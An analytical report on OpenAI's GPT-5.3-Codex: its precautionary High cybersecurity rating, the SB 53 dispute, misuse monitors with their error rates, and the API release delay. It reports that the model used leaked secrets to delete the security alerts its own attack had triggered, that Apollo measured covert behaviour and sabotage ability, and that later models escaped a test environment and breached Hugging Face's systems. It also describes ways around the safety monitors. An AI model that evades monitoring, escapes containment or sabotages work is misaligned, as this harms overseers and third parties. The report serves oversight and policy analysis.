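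The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs test results alongside other evidence and recommends a rating. Senior management then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model to outside users. When OpenAI uses a High model widely inside the company, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions. That provision later caused a dispute.

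### From past attacks to a precautionary rating

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that were useful in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
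|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | – | No material change |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios (53%) | 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) |

If severe attacks need all three skills, a model that clearly lacks one of them is unlikely to be High. OpenAI had used this reasoning to rate earlier models below High, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell short on consistency.

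Passing all three tests doesn't prove that a model has reached High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High on its usual grounds. It decided to treat the model as High without proof that it had reached that level.

OpenAI has since made this principle formal policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

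### What the three tests measured

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with common security tools and used publicly available challenges that its in-house expert had rated as professional difficulty. Each challenge took at least two linked steps to solve. OpenAI ran every challenge 16 times and measured whether the model could succeed within 12 attempts, so the score reflects the model's best work more than its reliability. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on this test.

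CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications, recreated in a sandbox. OpenAI gave the model a general goal but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. The score is the average success rate over three attempts at each task, which better measures reliability. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems.

The rise from 87% to 90% is small, about three more successes in 102 attempts (three at each of 34 tasks). OpenAI's security experts also considered these flaws relatively straightforward, and the test leaves out operating systems and other software where a flaw can do wider damage.

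Most of the measured improvement came from Cyber Range, OpenAI's own set of simulated networks. The model receives an attacker's objective, has to plan a route through several machines and then carry the plan out. Four of the 15 scenarios were new for this release. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of those, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved none. (OpenAI's text and table disagree about which earlier model solved one of the older scenarios, but the published totals match the table.)

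OpenAI reported that the model solved one new scenario by noticing that a server was running altered software, finding a copy of it, working out how it behaved and using what it learned to get in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them key technical details. In another scenario, OpenAI said, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that could reliably keep control of a machine over an unstable connection.

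The model also found an unintended weakness in the test system, a logging service that exposed secrets. In one scenario, it used those secrets to delete the security alerts its attack had set off. After OpenAI fixed the weakness, the model tried similar approaches but failed the scenario. In a second scenario, the model had used the same service to obtain a password, but it found the intended solution after the fix.

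Cyber Range's scoring makes the jump from GPT-5.2-Codex's 53% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% harder to interpret. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would still have about a 56% chance of passing. Some of the difference between two models could therefore be luck. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 60%, higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reported only passes and failures, not the number of successful attempts in each scenario, so the results don't show how reliable GPT-5.3-Codex was.

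### Irregular found a smaller change

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, evaluated a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It used three groups of short tasks, covering attacks on networks, research into software flaws, and avoiding detection. The system card gives the average success rates alongside those of two earlier models:

| Irregular's tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
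|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex only on network attacks, and it did not beat the general-purpose GPT-5.2 in any group of challenges. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model in the Codex CLI and the older ones in its own agent. The new model had web search and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. When it gave up or asked for a hint, Irregular made it continue.

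Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model often made partial progress, for example by identifying a plausible way in, but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". It also struggled to change course when an early assumption proved wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex had not completed any scenarios either, according to Irregular's earlier evaluation of that model.

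This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that the model made coherent progress through long operations on Cyber Range's simulated networks. CyScenarioBench, another organisation's test of a similar skill, may be harder overall, or mistakes that a model can recover from in Cyber Range may be more damaging there.

Irregular judged the new model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex overall, but described the High rating as a conservative position that warning signs can trigger. It thought the model could ease some bottlenecks for people who already had security skills, especially on narrow, clearly defined tasks.

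### How well the evidence supports the rating

The evidence supports the rating as a precaution. It is too weak to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could do what the definition of High describes.

The case for the High rating is weakest for automated attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI acknowledged that Cyber Range had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. It also acknowledged that the test networks were tidier than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. The model also failed the scenario that tested whether it could avoid detection.

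The evidence that the model could help find real flaws is somewhat better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and used it to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source software. Finding such bugs is closer to the second part of the definition than solving a benchmark with known answers. But CAISI's own specialists were involved, and OpenAI's summary does not include the number of bugs, their severity, or how much of the work the model did alone.

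OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. The flaws were already public. The comparison also leaves out the models released in between, so it cannot show what changed after GPT-5.2-Codex.

It is also unclear exactly why OpenAI rated the new model High when it had not given its predecessor that rating. OpenAI said the predecessor lacked consistency, but the new model scored only three points higher on the consistency test, and the text of the system card does not give the pass marks. The small gain may have crossed a fixed threshold, or the Safety Advisory Group may have given more weight to Cyber Range.

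Still, OpenAI had reason to choose the more cautious rating. Its framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Irregular's results make High look less likely, but they don't rule it out. If OpenAI had waited for conclusive evidence, that evidence might have come from real attacks.

### The dispute over California's SB 53

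Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover risks from developers' internal use of their own models. Developers have considerable freedom in writing it, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to implement and comply with it.

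The law also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. As written, the exception does not apply to the duty to comply. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

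The Midas Project's complaint was about the safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help develop it, and a model with strong hacking skills might get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to control it. Keeping the model out of the API would not reduce this risk, because it comes from OpenAI's own use of the model.

### "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy

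The disagreement is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment whenever OpenAI deploys a High cybersecurity model internally on a large scale, with no further condition. The risk column, however, refers to hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

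OpenAI argued that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both capabilities. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

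OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, which involves autonomy. Another table in the framework lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is also rated High. Before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said only that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

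The critics read the requirement itself more naturally. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should assess a model's autonomy as part of meeting the requirement. Instead, OpenAI used the model's apparent lack of autonomy to conclude that the requirement did not apply.

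OpenAI began monitoring internal use of Codex five months before the release. But the monitoring reviewed activity after it happened and could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics' reading is right, monitoring alone did not meet the requirement.

### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

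OpenAI's defence also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", a conclusion based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

However, OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It used substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had just scored well above its predecessor. The Midas Project pointed out that even OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

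Other evidence in the system card is mixed. CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis and more than 50 million tokens, and OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Irregular's results point the other way, since a model that cannot sustain a multi-stage attack seems unlikely to carry out a long one without help. Improvement also does not mean that a model has crossed a threshold, especially one that OpenAI had not yet defined.

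OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system, its average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These were short tasks with explicit instructions, so they measured ability, not inclination. But Apollo warned that the gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy is one of these.

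### What has happened since

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain, a review that Calvin signed, still referred to the violation as something "some have claimed". No public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has emerged.

Since 28 May, OpenAI has used a different document, the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It covers models released to the public and only "in some cases" those used internally. Its closest equivalent to the High cybersecurity level has almost the same definition but lacks the disputed requirement. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But according to Not For Private Gain, the company had not updated that framework by September, so the clarification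 promised in February was still missing.

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two later models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The breach made the risk behind the disputed provision much less hypothetical, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

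California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. It subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The state presented the case as a response to cybersecurity incidents, and it is unclear whether the case also concerns the February release.

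## How account-level safeguards worked in Codex and in the API

The High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse ready at launch. But defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that might come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. OpenAI therefore judged individual requests and also tracked each account's activity over time. This tracking is most useful when each account belongs to one person, which is normal in Codex but often not the case in the API.

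### From a request to a flag

OpenAI's system card sorts cybersecurity requests into three categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could also help an attacker | Explain why a login form is insecure and fix it |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems | Search a payment program for unknown flaws and prove that one is exploitable |
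| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems | Break into a competitor's server and copy its customer list |

If a security tester hired by a payments company gives Codex the request in the second row, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful ones or steer them towards something safer.

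The system card is inconsistent about the requests in between. It says in one passage that the model completes dual-use requests, and in another that it "safe-completes" the high-risk ones, giving as much help as it can without the dangerous details, so the tester might get a full answer or a partial one. In OpenAI's tests of how well models followed its cybersecurity policy, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was also more helpful with legitimate requests.

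Two further models monitor the conversation. The first, a fast classifier, checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls the safety reasoner, determines which of the three categories applies. The safety reasoner is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy. The monitoring covers the agent's tool calls and answers as well as the user's prompts, so it can catch a session that begins innocently and turns into an attack.

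If the safety reasoner puts the tester's session in the high-risk category, OpenAI may reroute the request to a less capable model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's documentation, identifies that model as GPT-5.2 and reports that rerouting can affect a single request or, after repeated flags, everything the account sends. In the second case, GPT-5.2 would also handle requests unrelated to security, such as changing the colour of a button.

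GPT-5.2 was weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex at only some kinds of attack. Irregular found that it did at least as well on all three groups of short hacking tasks. But on the same 11 scenarios in OpenAI's Cyber Range tests, GPT-5.2 passed 7 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10. Rerouting users to GPT-5.2 therefore probably hindered someone planning a long operation more than someone who wanted help with one flaw.

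A flag can also add to the account's record. OpenAI described a strike system that automatically assesses how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. Human reviewers examine some of the most serious cases. OpenAI may then send a warning, restrict the account's access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. It did not publish how many strikes lead to each penalty, and said its thresholds varied between products and would change.

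### How often the monitor was wrong

OpenAI reported the monitor's recall and precision. Recall is the share of content deserving a flag that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but very poor precision.

| Part of the monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Over 90% | Not reported |
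| Safety reasoner, on users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety reasoner, on the model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

At the rates in the last row, the safety reasoner would catch 888 of every 1,000 responses that deserved a flag and miss 112. With a precision of 24.1%, it would flag about 3,685 responses in total. About 2,797 of those would be false alarms, roughly three for every correct flag.

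These figures come from testing the safety reasoner on examples OpenAI chose to be hard, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version and cases on the border between low and high risk. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand. Most real Codex requests are much easier to classify, so both kinds of error should be less common in ordinary use.

However, very few real requests deserve a flag, which lowers precision. If only 100 of a million responses were dangerous, a monitor that caught 89 of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100,000, about 90% would be correct. OpenAI did not publish the false-alarm rate for real traffic, which a developer would need to estimate the risk of a wrongful flag.

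The topic classifier's misses also add to the safety reasoner's. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to 10% might never reach the reasoner. But the system may still catch a response after missing the prompt that led to it.

OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content, and acknowledged that this would sometimes block low-risk work. It also listed the low precision as a security risk, because false alarms use up reviewers' time and can delay them in finding a real attacker. Testers inside and outside OpenAI found ways around the safety reasoner, and the company concluded that the reasoner needed further strengthening.

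### Why users had to log in

With error rates like these, a single flag is weak evidence about a person. OpenAI had also concluded from its study of threats that the most serious risks are easier to judge from a whole campaign than from a single step. One request to scan a network may be a student's homework, but forty in a week, each against a different company, would look much more suspicious. OpenAI could only see that pattern if it could connect the requests.

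This helps explain the system card's rule that users must log in to reach the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The rule mainly let OpenAI respond to a pattern of requests, by requiring proof of identity from anyone who frequently used high-risk functions. Ordinary subscribers still had those capabilities by default once they signed in.

A login does not prove identity, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that banned users might return under new names. An attacker might also split a campaign into many small requests that each look low-risk, a problem OpenAI called "under-studied". An account record offers limited protection against this, because the monitor may not flag any of the requests.

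### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as the model, for people whose legitimate work was likely to set off the monitor. A security tester could verify their identity online, and a company could ask OpenAI to approve a whole team. The programme covered work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), taking malware apart to study it, and cryptography research. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could apply for a separate, invitation-only programme.

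Approval changed what a tester could do, but monitoring continued. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission. A tester who repeatedly sought help with harmful actions could lose access.

OpenAI expected the programme's checks to seriously hinder malicious applicants but not to stop all of them. Verifying someone's identity also gives only indirect evidence of what they intend to do. The main benefit of verification may be deterrence, since a verified user who commits a crime is easier to trace.

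OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. On launch day those teams could not spend the credits on GPT-5.3-Codex, because it was not yet in the API.

### One API key and 10,000 users

A start-up might sell a coding assistant built on GPT-5.3-Codex to 10,000 customers and send all their requests to OpenAI with one API key. One of those customers might be using the assistant to prepare attacks.

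OpenAI can run the same monitor on this traffic and flag the attacker's requests. But without further information, every flag goes on the start-up's record, along with the false alarms caused by the other 9,999 people. If each of them set off one false alarm a month, the attacker's flags would be mixed in with about 10,000 others. Even if OpenAI worked out that something was wrong, it could only cut off the whole start-up or let the attacker continue. Checking the start-up's identity would not help much, because the attacker is one of its users.

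A safety identifier addresses this problem. The start-up gives each customer a permanent code, such as "user 4821", and includes it with every request that customer makes. OpenAI can then keep a separate record for each code. If user 4821 accumulates flags, OpenAI can block that user without affecting the other 9,999. OpenAI doesn't need to know the person's name, although the start-up may know it.

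OpenAI controls account creation in Codex, but in the API it relies on each customer to manage its own users' accounts and safety identifiers well. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. A careless customer might use one identifier for everybody, or let a blocked user return with a new email address and get a new identifier.

A mistaken block can also be hard to undo. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide to general safety enforcement in the API, the company may first delay responses to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models and cannot currently unblock it.

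OpenAI has separate, milder rules for cybersecurity. Under the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold leads to a temporary loss of access, and requests fail with a "cyber_policy" error. If the start-up does not send safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

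OpenAI does not keep the content of requests from API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement. For these customers, it may also stop individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes partway through an answer. This is probably because OpenAI has less past activity to review.

When Codex reroutes a request to GPT-5.2, the user can usually keep working, though less effectively. With these penalties in the API, the start-up's software receives an error and must handle it, or the assistant stops answering.

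### How far this explains the API delay

OpenAI said only that it was working to enable API access safely, and it did not list what was missing. One possible inference is that it delayed API access because it could not yet connect requests to individual end users.

Some evidence supports the inference. OpenAI had built its safeguards around logged-in accounts, and the system card mentioned safety identifiers in connection with a future API launch. Fortune (2026) also linked the delay to the new safeguards, noting that full API access would let customers automate the model at scale. Subscribers could already run Codex from a script, but their plans limited their usage.

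That explanation is less convincing because safety identifiers were probably not new. OpenAI's guide to them refers to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If they already existed, OpenAI may have needed time for something else, such as adapting the cybersecurity monitor to API traffic or deciding when to suspend a customer. It seems to have written some of the rules before the model was available in the API, since a user on OpenAI's community forum quoted the "cyber_policy" rule for GPT-5.3-Codex and described API enforcement as still to come.

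The High rating cannot explain OpenAI's general practice of releasing these models in Codex first, because OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had rated below High. When it released that model in December, OpenAI limited it to paying ChatGPT users in Codex and said it was working towards "safely enabling" wider access. API customers waited about four weeks, longer than the 19 days for GPT-5.3-Codex. Safety might still have played a part in both cases, because OpenAI said in December that it was already planning its releases with more capable models in mind.

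### Wrongful flags and silent rerouting

The problems with rerouting became public within a week of the launch. On 12 February, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different from that morning. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, though Codex had shown no notice of the change. In a follow-up to their post, *Ask HN* (2026), the subscriber reported that the problem had returned even after they verified their identity.

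Other developers complained on OpenAI's forum. One accused the company of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take the model away from people who had been using it. The same person quoted a reply in which OpenAI told affected users to verify their identity through Trusted Access to get the model back. OpenAI also said it planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell users when it was rerouting them, which in effect confirmed that some users had been getting a different model without being told.

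At least some of the flags may have come from a bug rather than the monitor's normal errors. On the programmer forum Hacker News, a commenter named connorshinn replied to a post by usefulposter that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag people wrongly and that it appeared to have been fixed. This is one commenter's account, not a statement from OpenAI.

Some users also objected to the remedy. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one user complained about having to provide government identification and a selfie video, adding that "Paying $2400 a year is not enough". The same user blamed the identity check for the model's absence from Codex on the web. Another user pointed out that the model was available in the CLI, so its absence from the web may have had a different cause.

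None of these accounts gives the number of people affected. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* refers to dozens of reports of wrongful flags on Codex's GitHub page by the end of April, but cites only one from February. The April examples include routine changes to a program's interface, work for a machine-learning competition, and a video downloader that used its developer's own browser cookies. OpenAI staff responded to one report by saying it would help them tune the classifier. These complaints show that ordinary development work was wrongly flagged, but not how often, because people rarely report that nothing went wrong.

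Silent rerouting made the errors worse because developers who saw no notice did not know to appeal, rephrase the request or change models. They might spend time looking for a fault in their own project, or judge GPT-5.3-Codex to be a poor model based on answers that came from GPT-5.2.

By late April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and users could report mistakes from within the CLI. In mid-2026, OpenAI changed the process for certain GPT-5.6 models so that Codex tells the user when a request needs additional safety checks and warns that they may take extra time. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would not "silently switch models" through this control.

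The new design kept account-level penalties. Someone who makes many risky requests may face extra checks on everything they send, including requests unrelated to security, until their recent activity looks safer. Disputed warnings also continued. In August, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* reported that a user received one after using Codex only for ordinary web-page development.

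### The safety dashboard and Daybreak

On 23 June, OpenAI added a Safety Usage Dashboard with information about blocks to its API platform. This should make it easier for the start-up with 10,000 users to notice a problem before OpenAI suspends the whole company.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was dividing Trusted Access into levels. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, for approved defenders. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes what each one allowed:

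| Tier | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | The same models, plus GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | More advanced vulnerability research, proving that flaws are exploitable, and security testing |

A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) extended both tiers to customers of Amazon's cloud service.

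OpenAI also made its identity checks stricter by requiring individual members to protect their accounts with a physical security key by 1 October. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal an approved account, a risk that a one-time identity check does not reduce. OpenAI later found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members and apologised to them.

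In the API, Daybreak approval applies to one organisation and project. An administrator has to turn it on for the project, and the software has to name the correct tier in its requests. If a request omits the tier, the model may apply its standard safeguards despite the approval. On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, to the API. Organisations need separate approval for that model and can use it only from network addresses they have registered with OpenAI.

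OpenAI now offers its most capable cybersecurity models through the API, but only to customers it has approved. Its mid-2026 rules for Trusted Access limited use to those customers' approved internal users, and OpenAI told companies not to enable the access in an organisation that also serves the public. The start-up's own security team could apply, but it could not offer the same access to the start-up's 10,000 customers, even if the start-up sent a safety identifier for each one.

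## Whether safety or business explains the delay

OpenAI's only public explanation for the delay was safety. It also had a clear commercial interest in keeping the model inside Codex, though this does not prove that it delayed the API release for commercial reasons. The release dates of its other models suggest that neither safety nor business fully explains the delay. Even before OpenAI rated any model High for cybersecurity, it was releasing specialised coding models in Codex first. The High rating then gave it a stronger reason to do the same with GPT-5.3-Codex.

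### Three possible explanations

OpenAI said it was working to "safely enable" API access, which suggests that safety explains the delay. Goldman was more specific on launch day, writing that full API access "would allow the model to be automated at scale". OpenAI would also often not know which end user made an API request. If safety explains the delay, OpenAI would delay API access longer for riskier models, until the right safeguards exist, and would not delay it for models with little hacking ability.

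The business explanation is that OpenAI kept its best coding model for its own product. Developers who wanted it on launch day had to pay for ChatGPT, and OpenAI was competing for them with Claude Code and with coding tools built on its own API. This explanation is an inference from the market, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason. Goldman described AI coding as a closely watched race but linked the restrictions only to security. Fortune (2026) later called enterprise customers Anthropic's stronghold, which confirms the rivalry but not that it caused the delay. If business explains the delay, OpenAI would hold a model back longest when it is far better than anything in the API, and would not give it to competitors in the meantime.

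A shortage of computing capacity may also explain the delay. A company without enough chips might serve subscribers first because it can cap how much each plan uses. OpenAI did not give this reason for GPT-5.3-Codex either. It wrote in its launch post that the model was helping staff adjust clusters of chips to surges in traffic, which suggests that demand was uneven but not that OpenAI had run out of chips.

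### How long each model waited

OpenAI's announcements and API changelog give these dates:

| Model | In Codex | In the API | Wait | Cybersecurity rating | OpenAI's reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 days | Below High | None given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 15 days | Below High | None given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days | Below High | Safety |
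| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days | High, as a precaution | Safety |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | None | High | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day | High | The API needed different safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | None | Below Critical | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Within days of 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, or within days | None planned | Critical | – |

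The changelog also gives API release dates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) and GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October). It does not record when each model reached Codex, so it can't be used to calculate any delay between the Codex and API releases.

The API delay averaged about 17 days for the three models rated below High. It was 19 days for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the High rating made little visible difference. The type of model is a better guide to the delay, which ranged from 8 to 27 days for the four models with "Codex" in their names and was at most a day for the general-purpose models that followed.

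GPT-5.1-Codex may be an exception to OpenAI's habit of releasing coding models in Codex first. It reached the API on 13 November 2025, the same day as the general-purpose GPT-5.1, and was the default model in Codex by 19 November. It is unclear whether Codex users had it before the 13th.

### The delays began before the High rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, it planned to bring the model to the API "soon" and gave no reason for the wait. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) notes that the company had unified Codex two weeks earlier into a single product connected to a user's ChatGPT account. Releasing the next model in Codex first would have suited the plan for a single product, whatever the risks of an API release.

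OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) again promised API access "soon" without explaining the wait. OpenAI called the model its most capable yet for cybersecurity and said it was preparing for a High rating. But it also said it had not seen a meaningful increase in large-scale abuse, and it did not connect its security work to the API delay.

In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI said it was evaluating each new model as though it could reach High cybersecurity capability. The delay might therefore have been practice for releasing riskier models, which would make safety a more plausible explanation even though GPT‑5.2‑Codex was rated below High.

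A comparison with the general-purpose GPT-5.2 makes this less convincing. OpenAI had released that model in the API on 11 December, a week before GPT-5.2-Codex appeared in Codex. The two models had very similar hacking skills:

- In the capture-the-flag results in OpenAI's February launch post, GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.2-Codex 67.4%.
- On the same 11 simulated networks in OpenAI's Cyber Range, GPT-5.2 passed 7 and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.
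- GPT-5.2 scored higher on all three groups of Irregular's short hacking tasks.

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as stronger at cybersecurity than any model it had released. But API customers already had a model with much of the same ability, even if GPT-5.2-Codex was somewhat stronger on longer tasks.

The business explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.2-Codex any better. The model beat GPT-5.2 by only 0.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a company building a coding tool lost little by using GPT-5.2 for another month. OpenAI delayed its API release the longest even though it gave Codex only a small advantage. GPT-5.3-Codex gave Codex a much larger advantage, at least on Terminal-Bench, but its delay was eight days shorter. Christmas and New Year fell during the longer delay and may explain part of it.

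### Models built for OpenAI's own harness

There is also an engineering reason to release a coding model in Codex first. OpenAI trained its Codex models to work with its own harness, and it recommended GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only for coding agents in Codex or similar environments. API customers use their own harnesses, so they need instructions, and sometimes new API features, to get good results.

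OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is now available in the API* pointed developers to a guide on prompting the model. One developer replied by asking how compaction would work in the API. Compaction compresses a long session so that the model can continue when its context window fills up, and Codex did this automatically.

GPT-5.3-Codex may have needed something similar. It gives frequent progress updates while it works, so another company's software has to tell an update from a final answer. If the software mistook "I've found the bug and am now fixing it" for the end of the job, it might stop too early. On 24 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex in the API, OpenAI added a label that distinguishes commentary from final answers. Two weeks earlier, the company had added compaction on its own servers.

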